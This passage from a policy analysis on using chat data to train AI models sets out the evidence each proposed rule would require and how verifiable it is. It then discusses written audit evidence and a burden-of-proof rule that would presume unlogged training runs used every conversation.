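| 3. Consent to training | A dated record of the choice and of the screen the user saw | Developers could produce it now |
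| 4. Other people | Filter results on the regulator's own test chats, and attempts to recognise people in the filtered text | Only in part, because no test can show that nobody would recognise the friend |
| 5. Register | Dated entries and notices | Yes for listed uses, but nothing proves that the list is complete |
| 6. Training logs | Hashes, saved copies of the weights and repeated stretches of training | The records could exist now, but independent checking is still a research method |
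| 7. Prohibited uses | Customer contracts and usage records | In part for models on the developer's servers, none for published weights |
| 8. Withdrawal | An inspected deletion, or the log of a new training run | Yes for deletion and retraining, none for unlearning or for traces in other companies' models |

Existing AI audits commonly use written evidence. The *Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), an audit catalogue, asks developers who rely on consent to document that their model uses the data only for the authorised purpose, and to justify why less sensitive data would not have been enough. That is a sensible minimum for the first and third clauses. But a developer can document some datasets accurately and omit one it has forgotten or does not want to disclose.

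When there is no direct evidence, the rule must specify who has the burden of proof. Quebec's CAI found OpenAI in breach without proving that each web page in its training data lacked consent, because OpenAI could not show that it had checked. A similar rule for chats could require the regulator to presume that a training run with no log included every conversation the developer held at the time, unless the developer proved otherwise.
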